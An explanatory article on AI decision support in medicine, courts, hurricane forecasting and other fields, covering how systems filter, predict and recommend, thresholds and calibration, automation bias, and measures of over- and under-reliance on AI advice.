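# AI support for human decisions: filtering, prediction, recommendation and over-reliance

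## What AI decision support is and where it is used

An AI decision support system is software that informs or advises a person who then makes the final decision. Most of these systems rely on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, instead of following rules written by an expert. The output can be a flag on a file, a ranking, a risk score, a forecast or a recommended action. All of these count as advice, meaning anything the system shows the decision-maker that bears on the choice. Doctors see such advice before they make a diagnosis, judges before they set bail, and forecasters before they issue a storm warning. Much of the research in this field concerns how people respond when the advice is wrong.

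### A mammogram with a score

In many European breast screening programmes, for example, two radiologists read every mammogram separately, and each either passes it as normal or recalls the woman for further tests. If they disagree, a more experienced colleague sees both decisions and makes the final one, as in the programme that *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* examined. This routine takes a lot of specialist time. Several countries struggle to sustain it because they have too few experienced breast radiologists, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

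Now suppose software has processed the images before the radiologist opens them. Transpara, a commercial product from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gives each examination a score from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious calcifications (specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer) and soft-tissue lesions. Scores of 1 to 7 mean low risk, 8 and 9 intermediate risk, and 10 elevated risk, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. The scale is relative, with roughly a tenth of all examinations at each score, so a 10 places a mammogram among the most suspicious tenth. Screening finds cancer in only a handful of women per thousand, so most women with a 10 do not have it.

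The software's clearest contribution here is filtering, which means directing attention towards some cases, or some parts of a case, and away from others. In a Swedish trial of this software, examinations with a score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also filters within a single image by marking lesions. In the data behind *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*, it marked at most the two most suspicious lesions per breast and gave no exact number for lesions in its low-risk band. The radiologist can still look at the whole image, but the display makes some parts more prominent than others.

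Other decision support detects trends in a series of measurements. Some hospital software tracks a patient's pulse, temperature and blood results over hours and raises an alert when their combined changes suggest sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Radiologists also look for change by comparing a new mammogram with the last one. The version of Transpara in *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* did not take earlier examinations into account, so radiologists had to make that comparison themselves.

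A system can also predict an outcome, meaning that it estimates something nobody yet knows. The mammogram score predicts what a biopsy would find today. Other models predict events further in the future. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* (Yost, Callas and colleagues, 2026), a review of cancer models, describes attempts to predict which lung tumours will resist a drug, how long patients will survive after bladder removal, and who will suffer severe side effects from treatment.

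Finally, a system can suggest options. Transpara only gives a score and marks, which the radiologist has to turn into a choice between "normal" and "recall". A system that suggests options would display "recall" itself, or list treatments in order of preference. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer in free text as chatbots do, have made such advice much easier to produce. Yost and colleagues report that LLM tools that summarise a patient's chart, answer a question during a visit or bring up treatment options have already moved from demonstrations to pilot use.

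AI suggestions are harder to check than marks on an image. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, separates perceptual tasks, where the system flags findings in an image or during a procedure, from open-ended reasoning, where the doctor has to turn unstructured information into a list of possible diagnoses and a plan. A radiologist can look at the marked spot on a mammogram and disagree, but a treatment plan combines many judgments, so a doctor who wants to verify it properly may have to redo most of the work.

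In practice the four contributions overlap. A risk score becomes a filter when a service examines only the cases above a threshold, and it becomes a suggestion when a guideline links the score to an action.

### Stages of automation, and where support ends

The standard way to organise these differences comes from research on pilots, controllers and other operators of complex machinery. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted designers to choose these levels deliberately, because automation changes what people do as well as taking over some of their work.

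Filtering belongs to the acquisition stage, since it affects which information reaches the person and how prominently. Trend detection and prediction belong to the analysis stage, and suggesting options belongs to the decision selection stage. None of the four extends to the last stage, carrying out the decision, which in a support system a person does or orders someone else to do. In mammogram scoring, the level of automation therefore differs between stages. The software processes every image automatically and does much of the analysis, but it does not choose whether to recall the patient.

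MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes five levels of automation that Endsley and Kiris proposed in 1995. At the lowest level, the person decides and acts without help. At the second, called decision support, the system makes suggestions, but the person still decides and acts. At the third, "consensual AI", the system decides and acts with the person's agreement. Under "monitored AI", the person can only veto what the system does, and under full automation the person does nothing. Support therefore turns into automated decision-making between the second and third levels.

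That line is much harder to draw in practice than in theory. A caseworker who clicks "accept" on a recommendation may have weighed the whole file or may simply have agreed, and the click looks the same either way. Workload affects how freely staff can decide, and so do the rules for overrides, which are decisions that depart from the system's advice. If staff have two minutes per file and must justify every override in writing, they formally make the decisions but have strong reasons to follow the advice.

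A single workflow can also combine decision support with automated decisions. Under the Swedish screening rule, a radiologist decides whether to recall a woman, but the score alone determines whether one or two radiologists read her images. Similarly, if software ranks 500 job applications and a recruiter reads only the top 50, the recruiter decides about those 50 people and the software has in effect decided about the other 450. The level of automation depends on the procedure as well as the product. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study, used Transpara as an additional reader, while the Swedish trial used it to allocate readers. According to the manufacturer, both versions use the same algorithm.

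### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless speck has over-relied, while one who dismisses a correct mark over a small tumour has under-relied. Identifying either error requires knowing whether the advice was correct, which in screening may take a biopsy or years of follow-up. Overriding the software is not a mistake in itself, because the person is there to override bad advice.

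Much over-reliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence or to miss what the system did not flag. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two types. An error of commission is following wrong advice without checking it against other available information, or despite that information. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the system did not point it out. The recall over a harmless speck is a commission error, provided the radiologist could have seen that the speck was harmless. If the software gives a mammogram a 3 and leaves a visible tumour unmarked, a radiologist who relaxes and passes the mammogram makes an omission error.

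Omission errors are easy to overlook because the software raises no alert. They are also hard to attribute to automation bias. Radiologists, for example, also miss tumours without software, so one missed tumour after a low score is weak evidence of the bias. Researchers need to know how often comparable radiologists miss comparable tumours without the software. They need the same comparison for commission errors, since a person who follows bad advice might have made the same mistake alone.

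The idea grew out of cockpit research in the 1990s, when flight computers had begun to plan routes, diagnose faults and recommend responses. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, already used the term "automation bias" in its full title. The definitions of omission and commission errors above follow Skitka's *Automation*, the final report on a research agreement with Ames.

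One of her experiments shows why the comparison without an aid matters. Eighty students flew simulated flights with 100 events to respond to, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, against 0.18 among students without it. Six other times, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 against 83.68. An aid can therefore improve overall performance while causing mistakes that people would rarely make without it. The participants were students at a desktop simulator, so the experiment cannot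 settle how professionals such as airline crews behave.

Concern about automation bias has since spread well beyond the cockpit. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine it through cases involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus airliners, and the air defences of the US Army and Navy. They warn that it can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. Under-reliance has caused less alarm, but it also does harm. If doctors ignore a good warning system, their hospital has bought the system but fails to protect patients it could have helped.

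### Where people use these systems

The most detailed recent adoption figures come from medicine. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, announced in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* that 81 percent of physicians used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38 percent in 2023. However, the underlying survey, the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), labels the 81 percent as "any awareness or use" and includes in it 9 percent who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The share of doctors who named at least one use was 72 percent, up from 48 percent in 2024 and 38 percent in 2023.

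The rise from 38 to 72 percent is therefore the closer comparison, and it is still steep. It is not exact, because the AMA added the "unsure" answer in 2024 and lengthened its list of possible uses from 15 to 17 for 2026. The AMA cautions that such changes limit strict comparison between years. The answers are also self-reported, and no one independently checked what the doctors' practices had installed.

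Most of this use has little to do with diagnosis. Yost and colleagues point out that the 81 percent includes the use of documentation and scheduling tools. In the AMA's breakdown, 28 percent of doctors used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 30 percent used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Only 17 percent used it for assistive diagnosis, up from 12 percent in 2024. The most common use, at 39 percent, was summarising medical research and standards of care, up from 13 percent two years before.

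Those research summaries are hard to classify. They look like office work, but a doctor who reads one before choosing a drug has received advice, and may never learn what the summary left out. At least 17 percent of American doctors use AI decision support, and the share is considerably higher if summaries count. That share will probably grow, since 45 percent of doctors who considered assistive diagnosis relevant to their practice either used it already or expected to within the year.

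Outside medicine comparable counts are harder to come by, but the range of uses is wide.

| Field | Who decides | What the system typically shows |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | A judge setting bail or a sentence | A score for the chance that the defendant will miss a hearing or face a new arrest |
| Child protection | A call screener or social worker | A score for the chance of later serious harm or removal from the home |
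| Benefits | A caseworker or fraud investigator | Claims in order of suspected error or fraud |
| Hiring | A recruiter | Applications in order of estimated fit |
| Policing | An officer or analyst | Possible matches for a face, or places with a high predicted risk of crime |
| Weather warnings | A duty forecaster | Forecasts and probabilities of severe weather |
| Military planning | A commander or staff officer | Possible targets, threats or courses of action |

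These settings differ in how much feedback people get, which affects how well they can learn to use the advice. A forecaster finds out within hours or days whether the storm came. A judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether that person would have returned to court, and a recruiter rarely hears how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. The settings also differ in how much time people have. A social worker may have a day to look into a family's history, whereas an air defence crew may have minutes or less to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile.

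### Kinds of evidence

No single type of study can show whether decision support works across all these fields. Theory sets out the conditions under which advice could improve a decision. Studies that give people and models the same cases show which is more accurate, but not what happens when they work together. Researchers test that in controlled experiments, where they can deliberately give participants wrong advice and count how many follow it, though usually with little at stake. Pooling many experiments shows whether a result holds beyond one task and whether remedies such as explanations help.

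Randomised trials in hospitals, clinics and courts come closer to measuring whether outcomes improved for patients and defendants, but they are expensive and often cannot show why a system helped or failed to. Records of systems in daily use show how often people override advice, but seldom whether they were right to. In these records, judges often override advice, which fits poorly with the compliance that many laboratory experiments find. Case reports and official inquiries can reconstruct a single failure in detail but give little indication of how common such failures are. Laws that require a human to review automated advice assume that the reviewer will notice when the advice is wrong, and all of this evidence can test that assumption.

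## How systems filter cases, detect trends, predict and suggest options

To notice that advice is wrong, a reviewer needs some idea of how the system produced it. In most decision support systems, a program learns from past cases how to score each new case, and someone decides how high the score must be before anyone acts on it.

### From past cases to a flag

Training starts with cases whose outcome is already known. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, for example, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested tools that scan patients' text messages for signs of a medical hazard. The patients were on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three doctors labelled each message as hazardous or harmless, and these labels served as the known outcomes.

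One of the simplest tools in the study, logistic regression, gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. It then converts the sum, s, into a probability using p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Suppose a message starts with a sum of −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 5 percent. If "chest pain" adds 2, the probability rises to 27 percent, and if "can't breathe" adds another 1.5, it rises to 62 percent. These weights are invented. A real program adjusts its weights until the probabilities fit the doctors' labels as closely as possible.

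Larger models have many more weights and can pick up more complicated patterns, but they learn in much the same way. Many systems in use are simpler than the word "AI" suggests. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed risk scores in criminal courts and found that most rely on older statistical methods. The Public Safety Assessment, which American judges see before bail decisions, has nine factors with weights rounded to whole numbers.

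A model can fit its training cases well and still do badly on new ones, because some of the patterns it found were coincidences. Developers therefore keep some cases out of training. Basu and colleagues trained their models on 570 messages, used another 710 to set thresholds (the scores above which the system flags a message), and measured performance on a further 2,000.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, because the system flags more true cases and more non-cases. The message study included two versions of one tool that differed mainly in their thresholds. One caught 154 of the 165 hazards but also flagged 1,674 of the 1,835 harmless messages. The other flagged only six harmless messages but caught only four hazards.

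Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right, can be misleading. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5 percent of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95 percent of the time. Researchers therefore often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which is one minus specificity, for every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen true case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Desmarais and colleagues (2021), whose review Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six tools that courts use before trial.

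The AUC measures only ranking. If a developer halved every probability, the order of the cases and therefore the AUC would stay the same, but the probabilities would be wrong. Calibration measures whether the probabilities are right. Among cases with a stated risk of 10 percent, about 10 percent should turn out to be true cases. A model can rank well and still be poorly calibrated. Yost and colleagues describe a model of survival after bladder removal that ranked patients well by relative risk, but its predicted survival times were so far off that its developers advised against using them to counsel individual patients. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies of court risk scores report calibration.

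### What a filter does to 10,000 cases

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people for a disease that 1 percent of them have. The software's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Does not have the disease | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flags, or 8.3 percent, are correct. Healthy people outnumber sick people by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 10 percent of the healthy produces far more flags than correctly flagging 90 percent of the sick. If the disease were ten times rarer, the same software would flag 1,008 people, of whom nine would be ill.

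The filter is still useful because doctors can find 90 percent of the cases by examining 11 percent of the people. But it also affects their decisions before they open any files. If they open only the flagged files, they will miss the ten sick people in the other pile, however carefully they read. They won't find out about those ten unless the patients come back with symptoms, so the software may seem more reliable than it is.

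Reading the unflagged files as well would solve this in principle. But only one in 892 of them belongs to someone who is ill, and a reader who knows this has little reason to look closely, so the omission errors described in the previous section are easy to make here. A service that checked a random sample to measure its misses would have to read almost 900 unflagged files, on average, to find one missed case.

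Real filters can do much worse than this example. In the message study by Basu and colleagues, hazards made up 8.2 percent of messages, and the tools' AUC values ranged from 0.50 to 0.61. One screen caught 85.5 percent of the hazards, but for every 1,000 messages it raised 729 alerts and missed 12 hazards. Picking 729 of the 1,000 messages at random would have caught about 73 percent of the hazards. Several of the researchers work for Waymark, a company, but their results don't make any of the tools look good.

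### Trends and false alarms

Systems that detect trends have the same problem many times a day because they score each case repeatedly. A hospital monitor that scored 100 patients every hour and gave a false alarm for 1 percent of scores would produce about 24 false alarms from 2,400 scores a day. If one patient a day got worse and the monitor caught it, only about one alarm in 25 would be real.

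The hospital can raise the threshold, but then the alarm comes later or not at all, since the early signs of an illness are usually weak. It can also require two high scores in a row. If the errors were independent, this would reduce false alarms from 24 a day to roughly one every four days. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a patient whose heart is racing for a harmless reason at two o'clock may still have a fast pulse at three. Every real alarm would also come an hour later. A better model makes this trade-off less severe, but the hospital still has to choose between earlier warnings and fewer false ones.

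Hurricane forecasters make a similar choice every six hours. The National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official American forecasts, predicts each storm's position and wind strength from 12 hours to five days ahead. When a new run of a computer model predicts a different path, forecasters must decide whether the change is a real trend or a temporary jump. They usually adjust their forecast gradually, as the meteorologist Michael Lowry explains in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). They accept some loss of accuracy because a forecast that swings back and forth is a poor basis for ordering an evacuation.

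Because forecasters get feedback so quickly, hurricanes are a useful example of how professionals come to rely on a new system.

### AI hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Traditional weather models calculate future weather from physical equations, while AI models learn from records of past weather. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company trained its cyclone model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. For each new storm, the model now produces 1,000 possible scenarios. If 300 of them bring hurricane-force winds to a town, the forecast probability of such winds there is 30 percent. The company reports that, in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models.

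The NHC's own figures support much of this. After each season it compares every forecast with the storm's actual path. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the Atlantic in 2025, the DeepMind model had slightly smaller track errors than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, its errors were smaller from 48 to 120 hours ahead. The gap seems to have grown since. Local 10 reports that in preliminary figures up to 6 September 2026, the model's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30 percent better than the official ones.

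These checks are not fully independent. Cangialosi and Martinez co-wrote DeepMind's paper on the model with James Franklin, the former NHC branch chief who compiled the 2026 figures, and others. But a track error is the distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions, which leaves little room for judgement in the model's favour.

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) quickly adopted DeepMind's model. Its forecasters started using AI models in their operations in late June 2025. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that they relied largely on DeepMind's projections that October when they predicted that Hurricane Melissa, then in Category 1, the lowest of five, would reach Category 5. In 2026 the NHC added the model to some of the combined forecasts that its staff consult, a senior official told AFP in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane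 forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, forecasters kept their predictions close to those of DeepMind's model from the start. The physics-based models pointed to a weaker, slower storm that would strike farther west, towards Louisiana or Mississippi. Isaias came ashore at Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 hurricane. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the main physics-based systems predicted it at least a day too late.

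Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), and a single storm is weak evidence. The model's record over two seasons and two oceans is much better evidence, and seems to be the main reason forecasters rely on the model, since they cannot explain its output. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy says he is uncomfortable not knowing why the model gets the right answer.

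But a good record on one task does not mean a model will do well on another. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that AI models in general tend to underestimate how strong a storm will become. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested several models on storms from 2025 and found that AI models predicted the location of the strongest winds better than a leading physics-based system did, but underestimated their speed. As in the bladder cancer example, the ranking was good but the calibration was poor. If a warning depends on the forecast reaching a fixed wind speed, these models will trigger it too rarely.

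Human forecasters still do well on some of the hardest cases. The NHC defines rapid intensification as an increase in a storm's winds of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. It scores forecasts of rapid intensification by dividing the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and misses. Correct forecasts that nothing will happen do not count, so a forecaster cannot score well by never issuing a warning. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts scored higher than the models in the comparison. DeepMind's model became available only in 2025, so these scores are little evidence of how forecasters compare with it.

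Quick feedback also allows the NHC to check its calibration. Its forecasters estimate the chance that an area of disturbed weather will become a tropical storm, and they made 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. Their two-day estimates were generally well calibrated. In the seven-day outlook, storms formed more often than forecast in areas given a 10 to 30 percent chance.

### Prediction and proxy targets

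Weather forecasters predict the outcome they care about. In many other fields, nobody has recorded that outcome, so developers have the model predict a substitute that is in the data, known as a proxy target. The model may predict the proxy very well and still produce bad recommendations.

The best-known case is a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted each patient's future costs. Sicker people generally need more treatment, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The model therefore gave them lower scores. At the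 score where patients qualified for the programme automatically, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The model did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were fairly accurate for both groups, so a test that only compared predicted with actual costs would not have revealed a problem. The mistake was choosing cost as the target, which a doctor could not have detected from a single patient's score.

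Similar substitutes are common. Court tools predict a new arrest or conviction, which depends on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. In cancer research, Yost and colleagues warn that records of how a patient responded can reflect the doctor's behaviour or the timing of scans as much as the tumour. Some outcomes are missing. A bail model can learn only from defendants whom judges released, so it is hard to know how accurate it would be for the rest.

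Even a model with the right target can fail when conditions change. If a new cancer drug helps patients live longer, a model trained on earlier patients will overestimate the risk of death for those who take it. The model may still rank patients correctly by risk, so its AUC can stay high even though its predicted probabilities are wrong. A new scanner or laboratory test can cause similar errors because it may produce different readings for the same patient.

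A tool can also perform worse in real use than in testing. Basu and colleagues compared their real messages with 41 scenarios that doctors had written for testing. Hazards made up 66 percent of the scenarios but only 8 percent of the real messages. If a tool had 90 percent sensitivity and specificity on both sets, about 95 percent of its flags would be correct on the scenarios but only about 45 percent on the real messages. Colloquial language was also more common in the real messages, appearing in 59 percent of them compared with 20 percent of the scenarios.

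### From a probability to a recommended action

A good decision depends on the consequences of possible errors as well as their probability. Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 10 percent chance of a serious infection. Whether the doctor should start treatment also depends on how bad it would be to treat a patient who isn't infected or to miss one who is.

Let p be the probability that the case is real, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the doctor acts, something goes wrong only if the patient is healthy, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the doctor does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is better when

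(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the doctor should act whenever the probability is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent.

Under this rule, the flag alone is not a good enough reason to treat someone in the screening example. The average probability of disease among flagged people was 8.3 percent, just below the threshold. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 9, treating all 1,080 flagged people would produce 990 false alarms and leave ten misses, for a total of 1,080 units. Treating nobody would produce 100 misses, or 900 units. The flag may still be an excellent reason for an inexpensive second test, because a false alarm would then do much less harm and the threshold would be lower.

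The costs in the formula are value judgements. In a bail case, C_FP is the harm of detaining someone who would not have committed a crime, and C_FN is the harm of releasing someone who then commits one. Someone who considers the crime four times as bad as the needless detention would detain people above a risk of 20 percent, while someone who considers the detention four times as bad would set the threshold at 80 percent. Data cannot show which of them is right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold a normative matter and ask, for example, whether violent crimes should have a lower one.

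Anyone who sets a threshold has judged how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm, even if they never wrote it down. We can infer that judgement from error counts, as the message study shows. Besides the screen with 729 alerts, Basu and colleagues described a procedure that sends a message to a clinician if at least two of their 13 tools flag it. Per 1,000 messages, this procedure missed seven fewer hazards than the screen but caused about 142 more false alarms. A clinic that prefers it is treating a missed hazard as at least 20 times as bad as an unnecessary review. That seems reasonable for a possible overdose, but much less so for a mild rash. Users of a system that shows only a flag have to accept the ratio someone else chose, but they can apply their own if the system shows the probability.

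The rule also depends on good calibration. If a model's probabilities are half as high as they should be, a doctor who acts on predictions above 10 percent will miss patients whose true risk is between 10 and 20 percent.

Another assumption is that acting on a prediction will help. A patient may have a high risk of dying and still gain nothing from a particular drug. According to Yost and colleagues, cancer studies often don't clearly distinguish between predicting how a patient will fare and predicting whether a treatment will work for that patient. Only the second kind of prediction can support a recommendation to use the treatment.

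### When the advice comes as free text

A large language model can go straight to a recommendation. If a nurse asks it whether a patient's message needs an urgent reply, it may answer with reasons and a suggested next step, and there may be no underlying score for the nurse to check. The answer still implies a trade-off between missed urgent messages and false alarms, but nobody can see or adjust the threshold.

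Basu and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested three such models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three received the same instruction to put patient safety first and to escalate when in doubt, which expresses in words how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. The models returned only a yes-or-no flag, and the table shows how differently they applied the instruction to the 2,000 test messages.

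| Model | Messages flagged | Hazards caught, out of 165 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 305 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 286 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 3 |

None of the language models was cautious in the way the instruction asked. The clinic could have lowered the threshold on an ordinary risk score to catch more hazards, but with a language model it could only rewrite the instruction and test again. The comparison with the other tools is not quite fair, because only those tools had learned from local messages. But when the researchers gave each language model eight similar messages with the doctors' labels as examples, GPT-5.5 still caught only 43 hazards and Claude only 36.

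A developer could ask a chatbot to state the probability that its answer is correct, but the number may not be reliable. The chatbot generates a phrase like "90 percent sure" in the same way as the rest of its text. To find out whether such answers are right nine times out of ten, the developer has to collect many of them and count how many are correct, separately for each kind of question.

Errors are also harder to spot in fluent text. Language models sometimes produce made-up facts, called hallucinations, and a made-up dose looks just like a correct one. Yost and colleagues cite an analysis in which 48 to 63 percent of models' answers to clinical questions contained hallucinations without additional safeguards. Giving a model trusted documents to search reduces such errors, and newer models make fewer of them on some medical tests. Still, a single wrong dose or eligibility rule can change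 a treatment decision.

The answer also depends on how someone words the question. For the same patient, a doctor who asks "Can this patient go home?" may get a different emphasis from one who asks "What should I rule out before discharge?" Settings that control the model's randomness can change the answer even when the wording stays the same. Published tests often leave out these details. In one analysis that Yost and colleagues cite, only 43 percent of the radiology studies gave the full wording of their prompts, and only 17 percent reported their randomness settings.

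Finally, the model itself may change, because companies update commercial models without notice. Yost and colleagues mention one whose accuracy on a simple task fell from 84 to 51 percent within four months. A hospital that has tested such a model therefore needs to repeat the test regularly.

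## Theory: when advice should improve a decision

Even an accurate system improves decisions only if people use its advice well. Psychologists studied how people use advice long before AI, mostly with a set-up called the judge-advisor system. One person, the judge, makes the decision, and an advisor supplies information or a recommendation that the judge is free to ignore. In research on AI support, the advisor is software.

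### Weight on advice

In a typical experiment, the judge makes a first estimate alone, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate. Researchers measure the influence of the advice as

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of complications at 40 percent, sees that the software puts it at 60, and settles on 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 points between her first estimate and the software's, so her weight on advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. If the advice matches her first estimate, the weight is undefined because the calculation would divide by zero. The measure therefore can't show when a doctor keeps her estimate but becomes much more certain of it because the software agrees.

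Whether 0.75 is a good weight depends on how accurate the person and the advice are. If their errors are independent and neither is consistently too high or too low, the best weight on the advice is the variance of the person's errors divided by the sum of both variances. If both are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the doctor's errors are typically twice as large as the software's, their variance is four times as large, and the best weight is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. With human advisors, people usually move only part of the way toward the advice, as the psychologist Valerio Capraro explains in IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*. They often move less than the advisor's record would justify.

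### The override condition

Many decisions have only two options, such as whether to recall a patient, so the person either accepts the system's answer or overrides it. Suppose two doctors, Anna and Ben, each judge the same 1,000 cases. Alone, each would be right on 800, and the system is right on 900. With the system's advice, they do as follows.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong advice | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
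| Overrides of right advice | 70 of 900 | 30 of 900 |
| Right final decisions | 880 | 920 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 42% | 63% |
| Over-reliance (wrong advice accepted) | 50% | 50% |
| Under-reliance (right advice rejected) | 7.8% | 3.3% |

Both do better than they would alone, which is called augmentation, but only Ben also does better than the system, which is called complementarity. Let S be the number of cases the system gets right, G the number of good overrides and B the number of bad ones. On a yes-or-no question, reversing a wrong answer always produces the right one, so the pair gets S + G − B cases right. A person therefore improves on the system only if G is larger than B, meaning that more than half of their overrides are right.

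This is hard because right advice is much more common than wrong advice. If a system is right nine times out of ten, a person's overrides improve accuracy only if the person is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. Ben, at 15 times, meets this condition, but Anna, at about six times, does not. If the system were right 99 percent of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 99. With more than two options, the condition is stricter because a person can replace one wrong answer with another.

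Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a related result without assuming anything about how people reach their decisions. They consider a yes-or-no question that the person answers before seeing the system's advice, and they assume that the person keeps their answer if the system agrees. The pair is then more accurate than either alone exactly when, in disagreements, the person's final answer is right more than half the time both when they keep their own answer and when they switch to the system's. If the system is more accurate than the person, only the cases in which the person keeps their answer need checking, because the other condition follows.

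They also looked at data from seven clinical studies in which doctors answered, saw advice and answered again. In three, the doctors with advice were more accurate than both the software and their own first answers. In the other four, the software was more accurate than the doctors, and doctors who insisted on their own answer were wrong more often than right. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which strong software discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest that these doctors lost accuracy mostly by keeping their own wrong answers. In one of the four, a study of knee scans with simulated AI advice, radiologists kept a wrong first answer against correct advice 238 times, but gave up a correct first answer for wrong advice only 21 times. The other three studies show the same pattern.

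### Measuring reliance

Those counts are possible only because the doctors answered before they saw the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the final decision only with the advice and so cannot show whether the advice changed the decision.

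Most of the others used the first answer as well. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two such measures. When a person's first answer is wrong and the advice is correct, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which they switch to the advice. When the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep their answer. In the knee study, relative AI reliance was 16 percent (46 of 284 cases), while relative self-reliance was 91 percent (202 of 223). Asking people to answer first may make them reluctant to change their answer, and in many workplaces the advice is on the screen from the start.

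Questionnaires about trust cannot replace these measures, because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. As Raees and Papangelis point out, someone may distrust a system and still have to use it.

Low over-reliance isn't a sufficient goal either. If Anna accepted all the advice, her over-reliance would rise from 50 to 100 percent, but she would get 900 cases right instead of 880. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It separates how much people lose by following the system too often or too rarely from how much they lose by failing to tell its good advice from its bad.

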